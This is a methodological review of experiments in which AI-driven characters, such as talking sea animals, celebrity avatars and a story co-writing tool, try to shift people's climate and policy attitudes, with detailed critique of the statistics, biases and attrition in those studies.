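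The conversation had no detectable effect on policy support, even though people who doubt that individual action matters have good reason to want rules that apply to everyone, such as deposit schemes or limits on packaging. One possible explanation is that the animals asked for personal changes, so people had little reason to think about policy. Another is that the policy scale covers climate measures in general, most of which have nothing to do with plastic.

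Only the conversational format let participants write to a character, so the comments do not show whether people who read the facts or the static story had the same doubts. They do point to ways a better character could improve on OceanChat's. Conversations lasted three turns, so a participant who mentioned the price of refills in the first message had only two more chances to discuss it before the call to action. In a longer conversation, a more capable model could identify which obstacle a person faces and suggest something that person can afford and obtain.

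## What OceanChat shows about human-likeness, likeability and prior attitudes

Talking with a sea creature raised people's stated intentions more than reading its story did. One possible explanation is that people who talked with the whale came to see it as more human or grew fonder of it. In the OceanChat study, Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) asked participants in all three formats to rate the animal on both after the message.

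### The Godspeed questionnaire

Most of the ratings came from the Godspeed questionnaire. Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues adapted it from earlier scales in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety* (2009) so that engineers without a psychology degree could compare robots. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 between pairs of opposite words, and each score is the average across several pairs. The pairs for anthropomorphism include machinelike–humanlike and fake–natural. Those for animacy, or how alive the robot seems, include dead–alive and inert–interactive. Likeability covers pairs such as unfriendly–friendly and awful–nice, intelligence covers pairs such as foolish–sensible, and safety covers how relaxed, calm or surprised people feel. OceanChat added questions about empathy with the animal and about how climate change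 affects it.

Within each scale, people's answers to the different pairs tend to agree. Bartneck and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, at between 0.84 and 0.93 for anthropomorphism and likeability, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But this doesn't show that the five scales measure five different things. The pair artificial–lifelike appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, and Bartneck and colleagues advise researchers who use both scales to check how closely they are related. Experts who reviewed the questionnaire for the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) found reliability figures but no tests of validity or of whether the answers sort into the intended groups.

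In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), alpha was 0.97 across all the Godspeed scales and a separate measure of satisfaction, which is a reason to worry about this overlap. Alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, but a value this high suggests that one general impression, good or bad, influences most of the answers. The safety scale initially had an alpha of −0.27 because a high score on one pair means surprised, while high scores on the other two mean relaxed and calm. Reversing that pair raised alpha to 0.72.

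Bartneck and colleagues also warn that the scores are useful for comparing designs but have no absolute meaning. Even comparisons are awkward in OceanChat, because people who read the facts had only pictures and a description of the animal to rate, while people in the conversation rated an animated figure that had just spoken to them.

### A more likeable character in the static story

The table shows the differences in ratings, on the 1-to-5 scale, between formats and between animals. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

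| Rating | Conversation minus facts | Static story minus facts | Beluga minus jellyfish | Seahorse minus jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.276 | 0.391 | −0.441 | −0.456 |
| Animacy | −0.222 | n.s. | −0.172 | −0.234 |
| Likeability | 0.245 | 0.476 | 0.361 | 0.153 (n.s.) |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.280 | −0.067 (n.s.) |
| Perceived safety | 0.364 | 0.361 | 0.169 | −0.146 (n.s.) |

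Both formats with a character made the animal seem more human-like and more likeable than the page of facts did, but the static story had the larger effect on both ratings. The story's lead over the conversation is probably real for likeability (0.231, p of about 0.01) but could easily be chance for human-likeness (0.115, p of about 0.2). These p-values are rough estimates, calculated in the same way as those for the outcomes, using standard errors of about 0.09 inferred from the published p-values.

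The conversation also made the animal seem less alive than the facts did, which is surprising because a character that moves and replies should score well on rating pairs such as inert–interactive. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that talking with the animal drew attention to how artificial it was. A still picture with a well-written story gives the reader few chances to notice a synthetic voice or a generic reply.

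These ratings are a poor explanation for the conversation's advantage. Only the conversation reliably raised people's intentions to use less plastic, but if liking the animal or finding it human-like had caused that increase, the static story should have raised intentions at least as much. The conversation was visibly ahead only on perceived intelligence, and that lead of 0.075 is too small to distinguish from zero.

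The explanation could still hold if the static story had some drawback that cancelled the benefit of its likeable character, or if liking matters only when a character can answer back and ask for something. The OceanChat data cannot rule out either possibility, but they provide no evidence for the extra assumption each one requires.

The formats also had little influence on the ratings. The regressions used for the comparisons explain between 1% and 6% of the variation, so most of it comes from differences between people, including how readily they give high scores.

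### How much of the effect could run through liking

A rough calculation shows how little liking could contribute. It multiplies the effect of the format on likeability by the slope that relates likeability to intentions, which was 0.059:

path through likeability = difference in likeability × slope

- Conversation: 0.245 × 0.059 ≈ 0.014
- Static story: 0.476 × 0.059 ≈ 0.028

The conversation's direct effect on intentions, adjusting for likeability, was 0.173. Adding the path through likeability brings the total to about 0.187, of which liking makes up around 8%. For the static story, the direct effect was 0.039 and the path through likeability was 0.028, so liking makes up about 40% of the 0.067 total. Liking may therefore matter for the story's small effect, while explaining hardly any of the conversation's larger one.

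Even a much steeper slope would not let liking explain the conversation's effect. For liking to produce an effect of 0.173 there, the slope would have to be about 0.7, twelve times the estimate. The static story would then have gained about 0.34 through liking alone, far more than its measured effect.

The calculation treats the slope of 0.059 as the causal effect of liking, the same in every format. This could be wrong in several ways:

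- People who are fond of animals may both like the whale and want to protect the sea. The slope would then overstate what liking does.
- The influence could run backwards. Someone who has just decided to give up bottled water may feel warmer towards the animal that asked them to.
- A few word pairs measure liking imperfectly, and random error in a rating usually makes its slope too shallow.
- The regression adjusts for empathy and perceived intelligence at the same time. If liking the whale makes people empathise with it, and empathy raises intentions, the likeability slope misses that route.

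These errors bias the estimate in different directions, so 0.014 is only a guide to the order of magnitude. But even if the true slope were five times steeper, liking would still contribute more in the static story (about 0.14) than in the conversation (about 0.07).

### Differences between the animals

OceanChat assigned the animals at random too. Participants found the beluga less human-like and less lifelike than the jellyfish, but more likeable, more intelligent and safer. A likeable character therefore doesn't necessarily need to be human-like. However, each species had only one design, so the differences may reflect a particular voice or 3D model more than people's feelings about whales and jellyfish.

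The beluga scored 0.441 lower than the jellyfish on anthropomorphism, but in the abstract of the OceanChat paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues credit the beluga with stronger anthropomorphism. This mistake makes the results look like support for the idea that human-like animals are more appealing.

The evidence that people empathised more with the beluga than with the jellyfish is weak. The difference was 0.184 (p = 0.040), and it was one of 14 comparisons between animals. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite the beluga's especially strong effect on empathy as one of their reasons for studying a whale again. Participants thought climate change affected the seahorse less than the jellyfish (−0.233), but their ratings for the beluga and the jellyfish did not differ significantly.

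Comparing the animals is, in principle, a better test of how liking affects intentions than the slopes are, because OceanChat randomly assigned the animal and the animal affected how likeable the character was. But the beluga's lead of 0.361 in likeability, multiplied by the slope of 0.059, predicts a gain in intentions of only 0.021. OceanChat could not have detected a gain that small, since the standard errors for differences in intentions were about 0.04.

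### Where the ratings did predict outcomes

Each extra point in the likeability rating was associated with a climate belief score 0.783 points higher out of 100 (p = 0.026), after adjusting for earlier belief and the other ratings. People who found the character more human-like scored higher on green consumption, and people who empathised more with the animal chose more sustainable products.

Through likeability, the conversation would have raised climate belief by about 0.19 points (0.245 × 0.783), compared with its estimated effect of 1.286. The static story would have raised it by about 0.37 points.

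Among the ratings, awareness of how climate change affects the animal was the strongest predictor of belief (slope = 2.023, p < 0.001). This result is less informative because the two questions partly measure the same opinion. Someone who doubts that the climate is changing is unlikely to say that climate change harms belugas.

The slopes for product choice were 0.174 for animacy, 0.142 for likeability and 0.025 for anthropomorphism. In their advice to designers, Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the 0.174 slope to anthropomorphism instead of animacy. Designers who followed this advice would make characters more human-like, but the results link sustainable choices more closely to characters that seem alive and likeable. The conversation lowered animacy, which implies a change of −0.222 × 0.174 ≈ −0.039 in product choice. This cancels the gain of about 0.035 through likeability.

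All of these relationships call for some caution because pairing seven ratings with nine outcomes gives 63 slopes. If none of the ratings were related to any outcome, about three slopes would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

### Why adjusting for the ratings can distort the effect

OceanChat's regressions adjust for all seven ratings, which participants gave after the message. Adjusting for such ratings can make a difference appear where none exists, as an invented example shows.

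Suppose that half the people in each group love animals and rate their intention to use less plastic at 70 out of 100, while the other half rate theirs at 50. Suppose also that neither the facts nor the conversation changes anyone's intentions. Among those who read the facts, only the animal lovers like the whale. The conversation is more charming, so in that group half of the others like the whale too.

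An analyst now compares the two groups among people who like the whale to the same degree. Among those who don't like it, intentions average 50 in both groups. Among those who do, they average 70 in the facts group but only 63.3 in the conversation group, which includes people at 50 who like the whale only because of the conversation. The conversation appears to lower intentions, although it had no effect on them. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but sorting people by their liking for the whale undid that.

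Montgomery and colleagues use a real experiment on 1,234 people recruited online to demonstrate the problem. Everyone read a short biography of a state judge, and some versions added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. After the biography, the researchers also asked participants how far her politics were from their own. When they adjusted for the answers, the effect shrank to 0.057 points and was no longer significant. Among people who placed her close to themselves, the endorsement appeared to increase support by 0.257 points.

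Such adjustments are common. Of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 24 controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected.

In OceanChat, the error may account for part of the conversation's lead over the static story in intentions. The story made the animal more likeable, so its readers at any given likeability rating probably include more people who started out with little interest in animals, as in the invented example. The conversation lowered animacy, so people who still gave a high animacy rating were probably enthusiasts already. If enthusiasts are also readier to give up plastic, both adjustments favour the conversation.

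Running the same regressions without the ratings would address this problem. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that their results stayed consistent with other sets of control variables, but they do not mention leaving out the ratings in these checks. In their later experiment, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did leave such ratings out of the outcome regressions.

### Why "mediated" claims too much

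Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that participants' perceptions mediated the effect of the conversation, and their project page calls empathy and likeability "key drivers of sustainable intentions". OceanChat provides experimental evidence that the formats changed some ratings, but its only evidence linking those ratings to the outcomes is correlations between answers people gave in the same survey.

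The methods section describes an analysis of both direct and indirect effects, but the model is a single equation with the ratings as control variables, which does not estimate an indirect effect. The products calculated above come closer, but treating them as evidence of causation requires assuming that researchers have measured everything that influences both the rating and the outcome. Montgomery and colleagues note that the most common methods of mediation analysis all depend on some version of this assumption.

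Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn interpret the same kind of calculation more cautiously. They compared a speaking whale with a text chatbot and measured how credible each seemed. The indirect association through credibility was 0.125 for the number of sustainable products chosen (interval 0.057 to 0.208), about a quarter of the whale's advantage. They call this a statistical association, not causal mediation, because participants rated credibility and chose products after the same session, so it is unclear whether the credibility judgement or the choice came first.

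Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change the supposed mediator directly, such as those that randomly assign people to more or less human-like chatbots. Even these may not isolate human-likeness, because a change that makes a whale character more human-like may also make it funnier, clearer or more irritating.

### What earlier attitudes predict

In their limitations section, Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that OceanChat may reinforce commitments people already have. Earlier answers were the best predictors of later ones, with slopes from 0.86 to 0.996, and some of the regressions explained over 90% of the variation in later answers (R² above 0.9). For climate belief, the R² was 0.954 and the slope was 0.935, so someone who started 10 points above an otherwise similar person finished about 9.4 points above them.

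These figures show that people gave similar answers when asked the same question twice in one sitting. With an R² of 0.954, the unexplained spread in answers is about a fifth of its original size (√0.046 ≈ 0.21). Without this reduction, the standard error for climate belief would have been about 3 points instead of 0.66, and researchers could not have detected a gain of 1.286.

Stable answers do not show that committed people responded more to the characters, as the invented averages below illustrate. In all three scenarios, the facts raise everyone's score by 2 points, and the conversation adds 4 more on average.

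| Group | Before | After, if everyone responds alike | After, if the committed respond more | After, if the uncommitted respond more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted, facts | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Uncommitted, conversation | 30 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| Committed, facts | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Committed, conversation | 70 | 76 | 80 | 72 |

A regression like OceanChat's would give a treatment effect of 4 points in every scenario. The slopes on earlier answers would be 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the regression would explain at least 98% of the variation between the four averages each time. It would not show that half the people gained nothing from the conversation in the last two scenarios.

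OceanChat's slopes are closest to the scenario in which uncommitted people respond more, but they aren't evidence for it either. Random error in answers normally produces slopes just below 1, because people who happened to answer unusually high the first time tend to answer lower the second time.

To find out who responds more, researchers need to add an interaction, a term that lets the treatment effect depend on the earlier answer:

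post score = constant + treatment effect + slope × pre score + interaction × (treatment × pre score) + error

Here "treatment" is 1 for the conversation and 0 for the facts. In the table, the interaction is 0 if everyone responds alike, 0.2 if more committed people respond more, and −0.2 if less committed people respond more. A value of 0.2 means the conversation's effect grows by 2 points for every 10 points of earlier commitment.

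Differences in an effect between groups are harder to detect than the average effect. If researchers split a sample in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves has about twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. A scale's maximum can also make a persuasive message seem to work best on uncommitted people, because someone who starts at 98 out of 100 can gain only 2 points.

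OceanChat measured baseline attitudes before the message, as Montgomery and colleagues recommend for any moderator. However, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that answering such questions can itself change how people react to what follows. Someone who has just reported in a survey how worried they are about the climate may respond to a whale character differently from someone who wasn't asked first.

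## AI whale avatars and a return visit two months later

OceanChat left open whether its talking characters needed to be animals and whether their effect lasted beyond the survey. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn studied both questions in *Whale You Go Green?*, an experiment with 576 US participants, 287 of whom returned about two months later.

### Five conversations and a group with none

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six groups of 94 to 100. One group talked with a beluga whale that described the warming Arctic in the first person and linked people's shopping to its home and pod. A second group talked with an AI imitation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and a third with an AI imitation of the actor Emma Watson. A fourth group talked with an unnamed woman who had no special expertise, and a fifth exchanged typed messages with a chatbot that had a similarly ordinary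 persona but no face or voice. The sixth group had no conversation, and none of the groups read static text.

Each avatar was a still picture that spoke aloud, and participants could reply by speaking. All five conversations used the same facts about the carbon footprint of plastic bottles, refill pouches, glass and cardboard. The AI could mention the advantage of refills once, and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked. Conversations lasted at least five minutes. Across both visits, participants averaged 12 messages per conversation, compared with three in OceanChat.

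The unnamed woman and the chatbot had closely matched instructions, so comparing those two groups comes nearest to isolating the effect of the face and voice, but the comparison is imperfect. People speak faster than they type, so five minutes of speech may have covered more material. The language model may also have differed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, but the paper does not make clear which model wrote the replies in the spoken conversations, which were run by the speech company ElevenLabs.

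Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn preregistered their outcomes, when they would measure them, and the question of whether avatars would do better than the groups without an avatar. They did not list each comparison between an avatar and the chatbot. They also left one planned outcome, the intention to buy less single-use plastic, out of their analysis of the first visit.

### Four pairs of products

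The main outcome was the number of low-packaging products, from 0 to 4, that participants chose in a simulated shopping task. In each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), they picked one of two products that had the same price but different amounts of packaging. The purchases were hypothetical, so the task measured stated intention. At the second visit, the researchers changed details such as the colour of the soap so that people could not simply recognise the earlier pictures.

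The researchers measured attitudes with six statements from the GREEN scale, each rated from 1 to 7. OceanChat's measure of green consumption came from the same scale. The researchers also asked about intentions for the following week, support for climate policy, climate denial, psychological distance, sharing climate information and giving part of a bonus payment to a climate cause.

### Immediate effects

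The table shows results from just after the first conversation. The differences are adjusted for earlier answers and personal characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Average rise in low-packaging choices | Difference from no conversation, choices | Difference from no conversation, GREEN attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | 0.36 (0.18 to 0.54) |
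| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.43) |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.32) |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.06 (−0.15 to 0.26) |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.14) |
| No conversation | 0.57 | | |

People who had no conversation still made 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time, more than half the rise in the whale group. They may have guessed what the study was about from the questionnaire and the repeated task. Without this group, a before-and-after comparison would have put the whale's effect at a full extra product.

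All four avatars did better than no conversation by about half a product, and these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Judging by the width of the intervals, the whale's effect was at most about 0.5 SD. That is large for this research, but the comparison group received no message. For attitudes, only the whale's gain remained significant after correction.

The whale also raised participants' intention to choose refillable products by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, the only effect on intentions to pass the researchers' strictest statistical correction. No group differed detectably from the control in its plans to eat less meat or drive less, or in policy support, sharing or donations. The gains were mostly limited to packaging, which the conversations had just covered.

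### The whale against the other avatars

The animal avatar showed no sign of an advantage on product choice. Thunberg's avatar had the highest estimate, but the differences between the four avatars could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

The whale did better on attitudes, where it led the unnamed woman by 0.31 points and Watson by 0.23. Its lead of 0.14 over Thunberg was not significant. But the whale's instructions, unlike the unnamed woman's, included a persuasive strategy, so species may not be the only reason for its lead over her. An automated classifier, which nobody had checked against human judgement, detected first-hand testimony in 55% of the whale's passages and 10% of the woman's. A human character who described losing a home in the Arctic might have done as well as the whale.

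The face and voice had a clearer effect. People who talked with the unnamed woman made 0.40 more low-packaging choices than people who used the chatbot, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.67. The chatbot had no detectable effect, even though the same classifier found questions that prompt reflection in 84% of its passages, more than in any other group. This counts against the idea that being asked questions is enough for people to persuade themselves.

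A smaller experiment by some of the same researchers found no such gap. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had 92 people talk for seven minutes with either a neutral voice chatbot or an AI version of their future self, which appeared as text, a voice or a lifelike avatar. All three versions of the future self strengthened people's sense of connection to it, with no significant difference between them. But with about 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it is weak evidence that the formats are equally effective.

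Credibility does not explain the avatars' shared advantage either. Thunberg's avatar had the largest lead over the chatbot in product choice, at 0.60, but only 0.005 of that was associated with credibility.

### Two months later, before the booster

Returning participants repeated the shopping task before having another conversation, which the researchers call a booster. The study uses their scores on this task to test durability, but the scores do not show the effect of a single conversation after two months. Between visits, from 3 to 17 August 2026, the researchers ran an extra session in which people could repeat their assigned conversation, so the later scores reflect one conversation for some participants and two for others. A software fault left complete records for only 142 people, with 13 to 21 in each conversation group.

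| Group | Returned | Before first conversation | Just after | Two months later | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 50 | 2.02 | 2.86 | 3.24 | 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Greta Thunberg | 46 | 2.20 | 3.35 | 3.13 | 0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Emma Watson | 48 | 2.17 | 3.21 | 3.02 | 0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Unnamed woman | 46 | 2.02 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
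| Text chatbot | 52 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.67 | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |
| No conversation | 45 | 1.98 | 2.56 | 2.71 | |

Only the whale group was significantly ahead of the group with no conversation. This does not show that the whale did better than the other avatars, and the same caution applies to OceanChat's conversation and static story. The whale's lead over the other avatars' average was 0.33, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.66, and its lead over Thunberg was 0.21, or roughly one standard error. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn agree, and describe the whale as a promising design that has not been proven better than the others.

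The whale group's scores changed in an odd way for a lasting effect. Among people who returned, the whale had produced the smallest immediate gain of the four avatars, 0.84 products against 1.04 to 1.15. Scores in the other avatar groups then fell slightly, as expected if the message was fading, while the whale group's rose by another 0.38. The whale group's average gain exceeded that of the group with no conversation by 0.26 just after the first conversation and by 0.49 two months later, so about half of the later lead appeared after the first session. The extra session could have caused this, or the whale may have come to mind while people were shopping, but in a group of 50, chance is also a plausible explanation.

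The effect is probably also overestimated. With groups this small, an estimate had to exceed about 0.58 products to pass the correction on its own, so a modest lasting effect could have passed only if its estimate was too high.

Two months later, the whale's advantage in attitudes was 0.29 (interval −0.04 to 0.62), close to the immediate figure of 0.36. But only half the sample remained, and the data are consistent with either a lasting advantage or none.

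Some participants said the conversations had stayed with them. One person who had talked with the whale wrote that they now thought about refills whenever they bought something, though people who had met Watson and the unnamed woman made similar comments. Across all groups, people who had stated stronger intentions at the first visit later reported greener habits, and this relationship did not differ significantly between groups. This suggests that answers to the intention questions reflect real differences between people, but it does not suggest that the avatars changed what people did.

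### The booster

The booster had no detectable effect on product choice, as no group improved significantly more than the one that had no conversation. Scores rose by 0.22 in the Thunberg group, 0.20 in the group with no conversation, 0.15 in the chatbot group, 0.12 in the whale group and about 0.04 in the other two.

Part of the reason is that the returning whale group had little room to improve. Half of them had already chosen the low-packaging product in all four pairs, so the group's average could rise by at most 0.76. But the unnamed woman's group barely changed, even though its average could have risen by more than one product and had gained 1.05 the first time. Perhaps people only need to learn once that packaging is worth noticing, or a talking avatar is less striking on a later visit.

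### When half the sample is missing

Losing half the participants is not unusual for this kind of study. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment on Prolific, the recruitment site that the whale study used. When the experiment's five sessions were four weeks apart, 50% of people completed them all, compared with 80% when they were one week apart. But Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, cite a Prolific study that lost only 25% of its participants in a year.

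Who left matters more. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2019), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, distinguish the effect among people who return from the effect among everyone who started. To estimate the first, researchers need the returners in each group to be comparable with those in the other groups. To estimate the second, they also need returners to resemble the people who left in the ways that affect the outcome.

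The whale study's six groups remained fairly comparable at the return visit. Between 46% and 55% of each group returned, and returners in the six groups did not differ significantly on any of 29 characteristics measured at the start. Returners were less representative of the original sample. They were older than the people who left (41 against 37 on average) and more conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable and open to experience. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, but this can correct only for traits they had measured.

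Selective return can mislead even when the groups look identical at the start. In an invented example, each group has 100 people, all with a starting score of 2. Over the next two months, half of each group becomes more interested in packaging for unrelated reasons, such as a refill shop opening nearby, and ends up one product ahead of the other half. Fifty people return from each group.

| Group | Interested half | Other half | Returners from each half | True average | Average among returners |
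|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 3 | 2 | 25 and 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Whale, no lasting effect | 3 | 2 | 35 and 15 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Whale, lasting effect of 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 15 and 35 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

In the second row, interested people remember the whale fondly and come back to see it, so the results show an effect that does not exist. In the third row, interested people feel they have heard enough about packaging and stay away, which hides a real effect. Neither problem can be detected from the return rates or the starting scores.

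Selection would have to be severe to produce the whale's whole lead of 0.66. Even if the interested half differed from the other half by two products, about 41 interested people and only 9 others would have to return from the whale group, compared with 25 of each from the control group. A split of 30 and 20 in the whale group is much more plausible and would inflate the estimate by 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the interval puts its lower end at about zero.

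The World Bank's *Lee Bounds in Practice* explains a common check, in which analysts remove people from the group with the higher return rate until the rates match. They first remove the highest scorers and then, in a separate calculation, the lowest, which gives a range for the effect. The range can be wide when dropout is uneven. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), about 10% of people dropped out of a debunking conversation with an AI, while nobody did in a group given a list of information. The estimated 8-point fall in one belief became a range from 4 to 13 points.

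In the whale study, 52% of the whale group and 47% of the no-conversation group returned, so the check would remove only about four people. Without four of its top scorers, the whale group's average falls from 3.24 to 3.17. But the check assumes that the whale never made anyone less likely to return. In the invented example, where the whale attracted some people and put off others, the return rates are equal, so the check would remove nobody and leave the false result in place.

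The immediate results have the same problem, but to a lesser degree. They include only people who had complete records and passed an attention check, so they leave out anyone who gave up during the conversation.

### OceanChat and the missing page of text

The experiment makes OceanChat's tentative gain in product choice more believable, because here too, talking with an AI animal led people to choose greener products on a screen. Like OceanChat, it showed no detectable effects on policy support, psychological distance or sharing. The chatbot's failure is consistent with the follow-up by Doudkin and colleagues, in which plain chatbots barely changed people's answers.

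The clearest difference from OceanChat is in green attitudes, which the whale raised by 0.36 points here, while OceanChat's conversations produced a non-significant gain of 0.08. OceanChat's control group read a page of facts that could have raised attitudes too, which may partly explain the difference. In the new study, human avatars increased low-packaging choices about as much as the whale did, and still pictures were enough to produce this effect, so neither an animal nor animation seems necessary for it.

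It is still unknown whether any of these avatars would do better than static text. The chatbot is a poor substitute for a page of facts, because it gave most of its figures only when asked, while someone could read all of them on a page in under a minute. The avatars' lead over a good page could therefore be smaller than over the chatbot, or there might be no lead. Two more groups would help to settle this, one reading the whale's testimony alongside the packaging facts and the other hearing a recording of the same words. If the recording worked as well as the live whale, the voice would explain the whale's effect better than the conversation would.

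## Stories written jointly with an AI: the As-If Machine

*The As-If Machine*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reports two experiments from 2026 that, unlike the whale study, included a static story. They tested a tool that helps people write a story about their own lives under some possible future, such as a cyberattack on satellites. The AI is a writing aid with no name or face, and it never argues for a policy. The experiments therefore test interactivity and personal tailoring without a conversational character.

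### How the system works

Participants first fill in a form about their circumstances. In the experiment on science funding, the form asked about their greatest health concern (and whether it was a current, past or possible future problem), their finances, how they unwind and what they do on a typical Friday afternoon.

Four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then use the answers. The first writes the opening of the event, the second predicts how the event would affect the participant, and the third combines the opening and the consequences into a short plot. Participants see the opening but not the plot, and continue the story themselves. Whenever they pause mid-sentence, the fourth agent uses the plot to suggest the next few words. They can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it.

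For example, someone who reports a heart condition might read that they have called a cardiologist and the first free appointment is in 14 months. If they then type "I put down the phone and", the system might suggest that they start climbing the stairs and have to stop halfway.

In early tests, people objected when the AI completed "I was..." with a feeling they didn't have, so the researchers told it to stick to events and physical details. In the experiments, the participants supplied most of the emotion.

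Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%, but this understates the AI's influence. The AI also wrote the story's opening, and a rejected suggestion can still give a writer an idea. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with an AI, describes how the topics of people's essays shifted with the assistant's slant. For instance, a critical assistant often brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness.

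### Two experiments, each with two comparison groups

Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered both experiments and recruited US adults through Prolific. The first, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants and was about science funding. One group spent six minutes writing a story in which cuts to grants that train doctors caused a long wait for a specialist. These grants come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A second group read a story about a new immunotherapy curing a girl's cancer. A third used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

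The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and was about satellite security. The first group spent seven minutes writing about a cyberattack that disrupted navigation, card payments and phones. The second group read a scenario from a NATO workshop about the everyday consequences of such an attack, and the third again wrote about a celebrity or coloured sounds.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about psychological closeness (how relevant and easy to imagine the risk felt) and about policy. For the policy questions in the first experiment, participants said how much US science had benefited them and what share of federal spending the NIH should get. In the second, they used seven sliders from 0 to 100, covering the importance of satellite security, spending on it and willingness to oppose politicians who would cut it.

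The table gives differences in SDs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row is an approximate calculation from the published averages.

| Comparison | Closeness, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Attitudes, science funding | Attitudes, satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-writing minus static story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
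| Co-writing minus unrelated co-writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |
| Static story minus unrelated co-writing | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.60) | 0.52 (0.36 to 0.68) | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.09) | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.28) |

The gains in closeness were large for this field and almost the same in both experiments, whereas OceanChat's conversations had no detectable effect on how remote climate change felt. The effect on attitudes varied much more between the two experiments. In the satellite experiment, people who wrote about the attack rated the issue's personal importance at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 among those who read the NATO scenario and 69 among those who wrote about something else. In the science funding experiment, the co-writers scored only just significantly higher than the story's readers (p = 0.046) and not significantly higher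 than those who wrote about something else.

### What the unrelated stories add

Writing with an AI could change people's answers whatever they write about. It may put them in a good mood, make them think about their own lives, or make them feel they should take the survey seriously. The third group also filled in a form and wrote with the AI, so comparing the results with that group's removes most of these influences and leaves the effect of writing about the issue itself.

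This comparison also shows that neither static story had a detectable effect on attitudes. In the science experiment, readers of the cancer story scored slightly lower than people who had written about celebrities and coloured sounds. The difference may be due to chance, but it accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.16 SD by which co-writers outscored story readers. If the static story had been the only comparison, the first experiment would have looked like a modest success.

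The cancer story was unlikely to be a strong competitor to co-writing. The researchers took it from an earlier experiment in which 4,497 Americans read news stories about science. None of those stories affected support for funding science, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose researchers worked on that experiment. NATO's scenario was material for a workshop. Co-writing did much better than these two texts, but a static story written and tested to persuade the public might have come closer to matching it.

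Co-writing an unrelated story cannot control for participants guessing what the researchers hope to find, because a story about a celebrity contains no hint about satellites. The static stories are a better control for this because their readers could also tell which issue the study was about.

### Differences between the stories

The static stories and the participants' own also differed in content, most plainly in the first experiment, where the cancer story showed how past research had helped somebody else's child and the co-written story showed a funding cut harming the participant. One of the two questions about closeness asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding could affect them personally, which is close to what the co-writers had just spent six minutes doing. Co-writers scored higher than readers by 0.89 points out of 9 on this question, compared with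 0.58 on whether science funding felt relevant to their lives.

A static story about a patient who waits 14 months because of the same cuts might have closed much of this gap. The second experiment is a fairer test because both stories described ordinary life after a satellite attack. The advantage in closeness was just as large. But the co-written version still had its own content. The agents were instructed to explain how banks and power grids depend on timing signals from satellites, and then to describe several days of worsening disruption with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot".

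Researchers could test whether writing matters by comparing people who co-write their personalised story with people who read one the AI has completed for them. Giving a third group stories personalised for somebody else would isolate the effect of tailoring. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system as a whole, and suggest that later studies switch off parts of it, such as the writing suggestions.

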